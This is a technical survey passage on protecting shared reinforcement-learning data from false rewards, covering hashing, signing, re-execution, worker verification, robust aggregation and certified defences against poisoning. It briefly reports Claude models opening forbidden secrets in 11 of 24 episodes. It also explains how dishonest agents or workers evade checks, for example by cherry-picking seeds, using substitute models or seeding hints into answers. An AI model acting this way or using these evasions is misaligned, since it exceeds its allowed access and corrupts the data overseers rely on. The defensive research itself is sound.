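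| Re-execution in a sound environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Range and format checks

A format check confirms that a record has the right fields and data types, and a range check rejects rewards that the task cannot produce. Both take very little computation. The range check would reject the false rewards of 10 and −10 in the two-action task, where the true rewards are 0 and 1. Both checks would accept the false reward of 1 in the corridor, because the dock gives a reward of 1.

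Common replay software offers checks of this kind. Reverb, a replay store from Google DeepMind, lets operators declare the data type and shape of the items in a table. This declaration is called a signature, but it checks only the format and does not identify the writer. RLlib, a reinforcement learning library, runs on the Ray framework, whose security guidance tells operators to use a trusted network and run only trusted code. These precautions keep outsiders away from the buffer but do not stop a dishonest agent inside the network.

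### Hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. If the robot hashes its true record before sending it, and someone later changes the 0 to a 1, the record will no longer match the hash. An attacker who can also replace the hash will escape detection, so the system has to keep the hash somewhere the attacker cannot write. If the robot's sensor reported the false 1, the robot will hash the false record, and the record will still match its hash.

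*dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) proposes hashing a small reference set of trusted data before training on a larger dataset that may be poisoned. After checking the hash, the algorithm trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The algorithm then gives more weight to trajectories in the larger dataset that resemble the trusted ones, and trains a policy to copy the weighted actions. The hash protects only the reference set, so the classifier would have to detect a false reward in the larger dataset.

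The proposal also has a gap when the file with the stored hash is missing, because the algorithm then makes a new hash from whatever reference set it finds. An attacker who can edit the reference set and delete that file could therefore get the altered set accepted. In the written description, the program aborts training when verification succeeds, which is presumably a mistake.

Pandian and Kshetri show a simulated running robot before and after poisoning but report no results for their algorithm. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, had tested the weighting method without the hash on four simulated robots. In one test they reversed the sign of every positive reward in 20% to 100% of the trajectories, and the method kept 80% to 90% of its normal performance on two of the robots. That result is weak evidence of protection from false rewards, because behavioural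 cloning copies recorded actions and does not learn from rewards, so the reversed rewards could affect the policy only through the weights.

### Signatures and provenance

A robot can digitally sign a record with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who changes the reward in transit or in the buffer cannot produce a new valid signature. The signature proves which robot wrote the record but not that the record is true, because a dishonest robot, or an honest one with a faulty sensor, can sign the false 1.

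Signatures are more useful when they also cover which agent, policy version and environment version produced the record. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes attaching such version numbers to each bundle of evidence, along with hashes of its contents. It argues that this provenance matters more when data collection and training run separately, since records may be out of date by the time the learner uses them. A unique number on each record would also stop an attacker from inserting the same signed record many times.

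An operator who finds one false record can use provenance to find others from the same agent and to decide how far to roll back the learners. When agents forward records, each record should keep its original writer's signature, so that a receiver can trace it to that writer and not just to the agent that forwarded it.

A signature's usefulness depends on how many transitions it covers. An Ape-X actor sends 50 transitions per message, and one signature per message would protect them in transit. It would be less useful once they are in the buffer, because a learner that draws one transition would need the other 49 to check the signature.

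An agent cannot sign a false account of its own actions if it does not hold the signing key. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that carry out computing jobs. The agent can act only through recorded paths, and a separate program signs each command before it takes effect. This program runs on a network the agent cannot reach. After the episode, a verifier with no network connection calculates the reward from the signed record and the final state of the task's services. Anyone with the signed record can repeat the calculation.

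In one task, Claude models had to replace a leaked credential without opening other services' secrets. They broke that rule in 11 of 24 episodes, and a grader that checked only the final state would have missed this. Before release, Ghosh also checks that each grader gives honest solutions a reward of 1 and scripted cheats a reward of 0. The released tasks include 40 such cheats. The method suits an operator who runs the environment, but a volunteer who controlled the whole machine could probably extract the signing key.

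### Hash chains

Signing each record separately does not reveal whether records are missing. Suppose a buffer holds nine true records of B, each with a reward of 0, and one signed false record with a reward of 10, so Q(B) settles near 1. Deleting five of the true records raises that value to 2, and every remaining signature is still valid.

A hash chain exposes deletions by including the previous hash in each new one:

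h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ record_t)

H is the hash function, and the double bar means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Changing, removing or reordering a record alters every later hash. An attacker who can rewrite the whole chain could recompute every hash, so the latest one needs to be signed or stored where the attacker can't change it. A replay buffer routinely discards old records, so the system has to keep a separate log. At Ape-X's rate of 12,500 transitions a second, the hashes alone would take about 35 gigabytes a day.

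Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a ledger that uses SHA-256 to chain together every environment step and network update. To test it, Liu copied a log of 100,000 decisions and changed the reward in the first record without updating the hashes. The verifier rejected the copy at the first step. This was the easiest kind of tampering to catch, since a more careful attacker would have recomputed the chain.

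An early version of the ledger also hashed a label that had no effect on training, so identical runs produced different hashes. Hashing the priorities in prioritised replay would cause a similar problem, because a record's priority changes whenever a learner replays it. The hash should therefore cover the transition but not the priority. But then someone with write access could raise the priority of a false record without breaking the hash chain.

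### Recomputing the reward

A verifier with a trusted reward function can recalculate the reward. For the cupboard record, it would enter state A, the action "left" and the cupboard as the next state, and get 0 instead of the stored 1. It could then reject the record or correct the reward. This works wherever the false reward came from, as long as the recorded states and action are right.

A more careful forger would change the next state too. If the record lists the dock as the next state after a left turn, a reward function that looks only at the next state will return 1. It will also return 1 for the original record if the function has the same bug as the scoring program that produced the error.

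Verifiers can recompute some rewards from images. In a robot experiment in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model judged 10 recorded frames from each attempt at a simulated task, and the system wrote the rewards into a replay buffer. The aim was to give the learner more detailed rewards, not to catch false ones. A model's judgement can also be wrong. Other rewards depend on something the record leaves out, such as a person's rating or the private costs in Lee and Panagou's work.

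### Running the step again

By re-executing the action, the verifier can check the next state as well as the reward. It returns the environment to A, turns left, and finds the cupboard and a reward of 0. This exposes both the original false record and the version that names the dock.

Liu defines environment replay as a test that a record passes when

Env(s, a; k) = (s′, r, end flags)

Env is the environment, and k is the seed, a number that fixes its random choices from the moment it resets. The two sides must match exactly, in every bit of each 32-bit number. An early version of the verifier compared only summary statistics, which a single false reward would hardly change. The exact version ran about 2.9 million checks on two simulated control tasks, all with one hardware and software configuration, and every record matched.

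According to Liu, a pass certifies a record only relative to the stored data, the environment version, the seeds and the verifier program. It does not show that the claimed training procedure produced the record, that the logging program did not falsify it, or why the policy chose its actions.

A dishonest agent could exploit this by choosing its own seeds. It could run the environment many times and submit only the runs in which a harmful action went unpunished. Every step would replay correctly, but the selection would mislead the learner in the way Lin warned about. The verifier should therefore assign the seeds.

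Re-execution can also reproduce a fault. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) found that 6.9% of 14,601 environments checked for training a coding agent were invalid. Most of these failed a test of their own starting state. Running such an environment twice could give the same wrong reward twice. The training system removes invalid environments in advance so that it does not record their failures as rewards of 0 for the agent.

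Many environments can restart only from the beginning of an episode, so a verifier checking one randomly chosen step of a 1,000-step episode must repeat about 500 steps on average. Checking the whole episode takes 1,000 steps, or one per record, so auditing complete episodes is more efficient. But agents in SUPER relay only a few transitions from each batch. A receiver could not re-execute them unless the sender also supplied the seed and all the earlier actions, or a saved copy of the environment's state.

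A physical robot cannot return to exactly the same state. Its battery has less charge, its wheels may slip differently, and someone may have moved the cupboard. Repeating an action can therefore give a different result even when the stored record is genuine, so a mismatch proves little. An independent measurement made at the time, such as the dock's charging log, would be better evidence.

Missing actions from other agents cause a similar problem. If the first robot was blocking the corridor, the verifier needs both robots' actions, in the right order. A dishonest agent could make other agents' honest records impossible to check by withholding its own actions.

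Small rounding differences between computers may force the verifier to accept near matches, which would let an attacker make small changes undetected. Accepting errors of up to 0.01 in every reward could shift Q-values by up to 0.1 when γ is 0.9, according to the bound that Zhang, Ma and colleagues proved for Q-learning.

### Answers from untrusted workers

A worker that generates answers for language-model training may save money by running a smaller model than it claims. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) faced this risk in *INTELLECT-2*, where they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers from volunteers' machines. Trusted machines checked the answers and did the training.

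The main check, TOPLOC, uses the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally for each token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe how it works:

1. While generating the answer, the worker takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer at intervals of 32 tokens and encodes them in a 258-byte proof.
2. The validator puts the finished answer through its own copy of the model and calculates the same activations.
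3. The validator accepts the proof if the two sets are close enough.

The validator can process all the tokens at once, whereas the worker had to generate them one at a time. Jaghouar and colleagues say that this makes an audit up to 100 times faster than generation, and that creating the proofs slows workers by about 1%.

TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. One of its tests allows up to 38 mismatches among the 128 values. In the experiments, honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28. Using a different model produced at least 125, and secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms or missed changes in these tests, though they expect slight changes to a model or prompt to be harder to detect. On a 13-billion-parameter model, validation took 81 milliseconds, compared with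 803 seconds for zkLLM, a cryptographic proof system.

A worker can defeat TOPLOC by writing the answer with a small model and then running the large one over it to create the proof. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks how the worker chose its tokens. If a small model wrote the answer, the large model will usually give unexpectedly many of the answer's tokens a probability near 0. To prevent workers from ending answers early to save computation, INTELLECT-2 also requires each answer to either reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gives a probability above 0.1.

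The remaining checks cover the data. A formula assigns each worker's problems based on the worker's address, the training step and the worker's number of earlier submissions, so workers cannot pick easy ones. The validator also checks the file format and confirms that reported numbers, including rewards, fall within set limits.

None of these checks recomputes the reward. If a worker ran the right model, got a wrong answer and reported a reward of 1, the answer could pass them all. The training run used groups of 16 answers. If the other 15 were also wrong and received 0, the false success would get a GRPO advantage of 3.9, ignoring the separate reward for length. For mathematics problems, the validator could catch this error with little computation by comparing the final answer with the known solution.

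### How large a penalty random checks need

Validators save more time by checking only a random sample of files. In INTELLECT-2, verification usually took less than a minute. When a file fails, the system fines the worker and removes it from the group.

Suppose a worker gains g from each dishonest file, validators check a fraction q of files, and a check always detects cheating. The worker expects to lose money if the penalty P satisfies

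qP > (1 − q)g

If validators check 5% of files and a worker gains $1 each time it cheats, the penalty must exceed $19 to deter cheating. If they check 1%, the penalty must exceed $99. A worker that submits 45 dishonest files under 5% checking has about a 10% chance of avoiding detection.

This calculation assumes the worker wants money. An attacker who wants to damage the model may accept the fine. If 5% of files are checked, the attacker would get an average of 19 dishonest files through before the first detection.

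### Recomputed rewards in grail-v0

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system whose validators also recompute the reward for each answer they sample. They confirm that the worker used the assigned prompt and check a four-byte summary of the model's activations at each of 16 token positions.

Workers found two ways around the activation check. Some generated answers with a smaller model, as in the attack on TOPLOC. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to include hints or the solution itself, which left the model little to work out and made its answers much shorter. Recomputing the reward would not catch the second trick, because the final answer was correct. Templar Research responded by checking for improbable tokens across the whole answer and, separately, near its beginning.

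The system works in windows of about six minutes. Workers generate answers in one window, and the trainer learns from them in the next while the validators are still checking them, so a false reward can affect the model before anyone finds it. Templar Research argues that if a trusted worker starts cheating, this design limits the harm to one window, and reports that it did not destabilise training in its experiments.

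A worker that fails the activation check is banned for about two hours, or 20 windows. With a 5% chance of detection per window, the ban costs a cheating worker an average of one window's income per window of cheating. That may be too little, because the system bases pay on the fourth power of each worker's share of the output to discourage workers from splitting into many identities. A small worker that doubled its output by using a cheaper model could therefore earn up to 16 times as much. Validators would have to catch it in about 40% of windows to make this unprofitable.

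Random checks are also unlikely to find a single false record. The most productive worker generated more than 7,000 answers per window. If one of 7,000 answers had a false reward, a validator that recomputed 20 of the rewards would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. A worker that added one false reward in every window would go undetected for about 35 hours on average.

### Settling disputes with a referee

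INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 both need trusted validators that can run the model. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, reduce that requirement by giving the same task to two or more providers. If their results agree, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds the error in three steps:

1. The providers send hashes of their saved progress, and the referee finds the first training step at which they differ.
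2. They send hashes of the operations within that step, and the referee finds the first operation at which they differ.
3. If the providers claim different results from the same inputs, the referee runs that one operation to see who is right.

The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but may accept a false result if all of them are dishonest. Providers that use the same data centre could also make the same mistake.

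Honest providers must get identical results for this to work, but computers round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Verde therefore fixes the order of operations. On one type of graphics processor, this made training a language model with about a billion parameters take 67% longer. Two providers would together need about 3.3 times the processor time of ordinary training. On a less powerful processor, training took almost five times as long, not counting the second provider. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task.

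Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a cheaper arrangement in which one provider does all the training and another repeats a randomly chosen part. Like other random checks, this relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the work.

Gensyn compares Verde's guarantee to a signature on a cheque, which shows who signed it but not whether the account has any money. The providers agree on the training data before they start. If that data includes the false 1 from the cupboard, honest providers will all learn the same wrong Q-value, and the referee will have no dispute to settle.

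## Can statistics tell a false reward from a rare true one?

Statistics can distinguish a false reward from a rare true one only when several agents have tried the same action often enough for a dishonest agent's average reward to stand out. A single high reward from one agent may be an attack or the kind of discovery that sharing is meant to pass on, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which.

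### Why a simple filter fails

Suppose the shared buffer in the corridor example holds 999 rewards of 0 and one reward of 1. A common filter discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation here is about 0.03, so the 1 is about 32 standard deviations from the mean. The filter therefore discards it, whether it is a false reward from the cupboard or a true one from the first robot to reach the dock, which would be the most useful record in the buffer.

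Comparing each reward only with others for the same state and action would be fairer, but it takes many records. In the earlier example, B has nine true rewards of 0 and one false 10. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the 10 lies exactly three standard deviations from the mean and the filter keeps it. No value among ten can lie further out, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation.

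A filter based on the median would remove the false reward of 10. But if an action truly gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the filter would remove those rewards too, and the learner would value the action at 0 instead of 1. Priorities designed for noisy rewards have the same problem, since they don't use the source of a record either.

### What the source of a record adds

Suppose ten agents have each recorded B 100 times, and 100 of the 1,000 rewards are 10s. If B's true reward is 10 one time in ten, each agent's average will be near 1, usually within 0.6 of it. If B's reward is always 0 and one agent has a sensor stuck at 10, that agent's average will be 10 and the others' will be 0. The pooled rewards are the same in both cases, so a learner can tell the cases apart only if each record identifies the agent that wrote it, for example with a signature.

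Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this advantage. Let σ measure the noise in the true rewards and ε be the corrupt fraction. With M records and no sources, the smallest achievable error in the average is about

σ(ε + 1/√M)

With m agents that each supply n records, it is about

(σ/√n)(ε + 1/√m)

These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. If σ is 1, ε is 0.1 and ten agents supply 100 records each, the error is about 0.13 without sources and 0.04 with them. With 10,000 records each, it is still about 0.10 without sources but falls to 0.004 with them. Honest agents disagree less as they supply more data, which makes a dishonest agent easier to detect, but only if the learner knows which records came from the same agent.

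### How Weighted-Clique works

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, Weighted-Clique, estimates an average from several agents' reports when some of the agents may be lying. For a given state and action, it works as follows:

1. Each agent reports its average and the number of records behind it.
2. The server caps the largest counts. It treats the 2εm largest batches as if they were only as large as the next largest one.
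3. Around each average, the server builds an interval that extends (σ/√n)√(2 ln(2m/δ)) on either side, where n is the agent's capped count and δ is the allowed probability of failure.
4. The server finds the largest set of agents whose intervals all share a common point.
5. It averages the reports from that set, weighted by the capped counts.

The name comes from graph theory, where a clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. Finding the largest clique is usually hard, but for intervals on a line, the server only has to sort the endpoints and scan through them.

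Suppose ten agents have 100 rewards each and one of the agents is dishonest. If the true average is 0, σ is 1 and δ is 0.05, each interval extends about 0.35 on either side of the reported average. The honest averages will mostly lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so their intervals overlap. If the dishonest agent reports an average of 10, its interval runs from 9.65 to 10.35 and overlaps none of the others, so the server drops the report. If it reports 0.5, its interval starts at 0.15 and may well overlap all the others. The server would then include the report, which would shift the final average by 0.05.

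The cap stops a dishonest agent from gaining influence by claiming more data. Suppose it reports an average of 0.2 and claims a million records. Its interval would be very narrow but would probably still overlap the others. Without a cap, the report would pull the weighted average to almost exactly 0.2. The cap makes the server count the million records as 100, so the report shifts the average by only 0.02.

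### How accurate the estimate can be

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most

2σ√(2 ln(2/δ)) / √S + 8εmσ√(c · 2 ln(2m/δ)) / S

Here c is the cap and S is the sum of the capped counts. The first term is the ordinary uncertainty of an average, and the second is the error that dishonesty can add. In the example, they come to 0.17 and 0.28, a total of 0.45. This total is a worst-case guarantee, so it is much larger than the shift of 0.05 above. With 10,000 rewards per agent, the total falls to 0.045.

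The guarantee holds for any dishonest fraction below one half, as long as at least 2εm + 1 agents have some records of the action. No method could tolerate a dishonest majority, because the dishonest agents could imitate the honest ones.

The bound does not improve when one honest agent has far more data than the rest. Suppose eight honest agents have 100 records each and a ninth has a million. The ninth agent's average would be accurate to about 0.001, but a dishonest tenth agent could also submit a million records, drawn from a slightly different distribution. The other eight agents have only 800 records in total, enough to estimate the average to within about 0.035, which is too imprecise to show which of the two is dishonest. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of roughly this size, so no algorithm can make full use of the data from an honest agent that has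 explored much further than its peers.

Rare rewards make the problem even harder. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 one time in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.1. If the server has no information except that rewards lie between 0 and 100, the safe choice of σ is half that range, or 50. With ten agents and 100 records each, every interval then extends about 17 on either side. A dishonest agent could report an average of 17, stay in the overlapping set and raise the final estimate by 1.7, to many times the true value. Narrowing the intervals to 0.1 on either side would take about 3 million records of that action from each agent.

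### Waiting before reporting

*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that send summaries to a server. In ordinary federated Q-learning, agents act on each noisy sample as it arrives, so even honest agents can look very different from each other. In this method, each agent collects a long run of samples before reporting a single, much less noisy estimate.

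The server sorts the reports into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. With ten agents in five groups of two, two dishonest agents can spoil at most two groups, so the median stays within the range of the honest groups' averages. With T samples per agent, the error caused by dishonest agents shrinks roughly as √ε/√T.

Their later trimmed-mean method, which has an error term of ε/√T, does better when few agents are dishonest. If 1% of the agents lie, ε is a tenth of √ε. Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can remove this term, so even the best defence loses some accuracy when unreliable agents take part. The method extends to agents that each see only part of the environment, provided that enough agents can report on every state and action.

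### From averages to a policy

Agents need an accurate average for each action, and they also need to know what the action leads to. Chen and colleagues built two learning algorithms on Weighted-Clique.

In the online version, Byzan-UCBVI, the agents are still exploring. All the honest agents follow the same policy, which keeps their record counts similar. An agent requests an update when its count for some state and action has doubled. To perform the update, the server works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it sends out the values of the next states, each agent returns its average of reward plus next-state value, and Weighted-Clique combines the reports. Each agent can trigger only a limited number of updates, so a dishonest one can't flood the server with requests.

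The server adds the estimate's margin of error to the value of each action, which encourages agents to try actions they know little about. If too few agents have tried an action, the server ignores their reports and gives the action the highest possible value. This gives the other agents a reason to try it, and their results will confirm or correct the first robot's report of a dock. The extra exploration is a minor drawback in the corridor but a larger one where a bad action breaks the robot.

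With m agents, this version tolerates a dishonest fraction ε of up to (1/3)(1 − 1/m), which is three agents when m is ten. The limit is lower than for a single average because the honest agents must be able to supply the 2εm + 1 reports on their own. With three dishonest agents in ten, that is seven reports, exactly the number of honest agents. Chen and colleagues prove that the total reward lost to learning grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. With 100 agents, up to ten dishonest ones don't change how the main term of the bound on this loss grows.

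The offline version, Byzan-PEVI, is the closest of these methods to a shared buffer because it learns from fixed batches of transitions labelled by source. It tolerates dishonest agents if they make up less than a third of the total. Since the learner can't collect more data, it subtracts the margin of error instead of adding it, and it gives a value of 0 to any action that too few agents have recorded. With ten agents, one of them dishonest, the minimum is three, so the learner would disregard the dock if only one or two robots had ever reached it. This rule protects the algorithm from invented discoveries by ignoring every discovery that too few agents have recorded, including real ones.

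### What these guarantees assume

The proofs cover tasks small enough for the server to keep a separate average for every state and action, and Chen and colleagues leave neural networks as an open question.

The agents must also be in identical environments, because otherwise the server could mistake honest reports for lies and drop them.

Each agent must have only one identity. An attacker who registers ten identities alongside nine honest agents has a majority. Signatures don't prevent this, because one person can hold several keys.

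Finally, the agents need enough visits to each state they are learning about. If an agent reaches a certain state and action once in 10,000 steps, collecting the 100 rewards in the example above takes a million steps. Sharing would help most with the rarest events, but agents have the fewest reports of those events to compare.

### Limiting what any record can do

A learner can also limit how much any one record can affect what it learns, without judging whether the record is false. Certified defences do this for fixed datasets. They guarantee that a stated number of corrupted records, with false rewards of any size, can't change a decision or can't reduce performance below a stated level.

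*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits a dataset of trajectories into parts, trains a separate policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. A hash of each trajectory determines which part it goes into, so changing one trajectory can't move any others. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote for A and 15 for B. An attacker who corrupts one part can switch one vote from A to B, which narrows the lead of 20 by two. A therefore stays ahead even if nine parts are corrupted. The attacker could add nine false trajectories without changing the action, but replace only four, since each replacement may affect two parts, the one that held the old trajectory and the one that receives the new one.

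Voting doesn't require knowing where records came from or which ones are false. But it treats a rare true reward the same way as a false one. If only one trajectory in the dataset reaches the dock, only one of the 50 policies will learn about it, and the other 49 can outvote that policy.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulator. They also tried combining votes from several recent steps. This made decisions in Freeway more robust, because the best action there seldom changes from one step to the next. In Breakout, where the best action changes quickly, combining votes over four steps cut the average score of policies trained with DQN from 60 to 15, even without an attack.

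Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to every training update and train 50 policies in this way. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee originally meant to protect personal data. It ensures that changing a few records changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. In its simplest form, and ignoring a small correction, the guarantee is

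reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−c) × reward without poisoning

where c grows with the number of corrupted records. When c reaches 0.69, the guaranteed reward is half the original.

The table compares the two methods for policies trained with DQN, at noise levels that give rewards similar to COPA's. The last two columns show the average number of changes a decision can withstand.

| Game | Training | Reward on clean data | Altered trajectories tolerated | Altered transitions tolerated |
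|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | not certified |
| Freeway | With noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | not certified |
| Breakout | With noise | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Each dataset contained 2 million transitions, so the guarantee for an average decision in Breakout covers about one altered transition in 250,000. Tampering with a single Ape-X message would exceed that limit and void the guarantee, though the attack might still fail.

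The guarantees for total reward look stronger. Liu and colleagues report that their noise-based method keeps at least half the reward in Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. The gap is probably overstated. The Freeway dataset had 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one, so the COPA figure presumably comes from a larger dataset. The noise-based method does clearly apply more widely, since it works in random environments and with continuous actions. COPA can't handle random environments, and it has to search through every course a game could take under attack, which limited its reward guarantees to the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

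For the same guaranteed reward, the noise-based method tolerates about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories. In Freeway, it tolerates 70 altered trajectories, or 7.17% of them, so the limit for transitions would be roughly 700, or 0.035% of the data. Someone who can edit individual records in a buffer can therefore reach the limit of the guarantee by changing far fewer records than someone who corrupts whole trajectories.

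Noise limits the influence of true and false records equally. If removing any single record would barely change a learner's behavior, the learner can't have learned much from the only record of the dock. Both methods also assume a fixed dataset, so their guarantees don't account for how a misled agent would change the data it later adds to a live buffer.

### Working backwards from the attacker's aim

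*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) looks for signs of an attack in the pattern of the rewards. It assumes the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make a particular policy look best by a chosen margin. Such an attacker stops once each alternative policy trails by exactly that margin, so alternatives that trail by the same amount are suspicious.

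To make B look better than A by 0.1 in the two-action task with the smallest sum of squared changes, the attacker would lower A's reward from 1 to 0.45 and raise B's from 0 to 0.55. A learner that knows the attacker's margin sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and infers that the true rewards could be 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, for any x ≥ 0. If it always chose B, its true reward could be arbitrarily low. If it chooses each action half the time, x cancels out and it earns 0.5 on average for any x. That is less than the 1 it could earn from A, but more than the 0 it would earn by trusting the false rewards and choosing B.

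Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true score is always at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a four-state chain, an undefended learner scored −0.42, a defended one scored 0.03, and the best possible score was 0.34.

The learner needs only an upper limit on the margin. If the limit is too low, the learner treats the data as clean and adopts the attacker's policy. If it is too high and the rewards are genuine, the learner may lose reward unnecessarily. In the example, if 0.45 and 0.55 were the true rewards, choosing at random would lower its average reward by 0.05 per step. Small random errors in the rewards also weaken the defence because they break the exact ties it checks for.

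A single false record doesn't fit the assumed pattern. Suppose someone raises B from 0 to 10 and leaves A at 1. A learner that considers any margin possible will again choose each action half the time, and its theoretical guarantee is at least 5.5. It will actually earn 0.5. The guarantee fails because it assumes a cost-minimising attacker, who would have changed A as well. The method also applies only to a single agent in a small task, and assumes the learner knows how the environment responds to actions.

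### Comparing whole networks

When agents share network parameters instead of transitions, each report is a list of many thousands of numbers, and taking the median of each number separately can combine parts of networks that don't belong together. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues instead use the medoid, which is the report with the smallest total distance to all the others. If five agents report the values 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, the average is 2.08 but the medoid is 0.1. A soft-medoid averages all the reports, using weights that drop steeply as a report's total distance to the others grows.

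Both versions keep the result bounded as long as most agents in each neighbourhood (an agent and those it exchanges parameters with) are honest. Bhowmick and colleagues tested them on eight agents, each learning to control its own simulated robot. The soft-medoid gave the highest average reward both without an attack and when an attacker altered the parameters that one agent sent to a neighbour. But the attacks were designed to defeat averages and medians, not medoids. The attacker also targeted an agent with two neighbours, whereas four of the eight agents had only one and would have had no honest majority if the attacker had controlled that neighbour.

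The medoid also penalises an agent for being different. If only one robot has found the dock, its network will probably be the furthest from the rest, and the others will give it little or no weight.

Any method that looks for unusual reports is affected by how much honest reports vary. Hossain and La (2023) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that noise added to shared values for privacy can make false values harder to detect.
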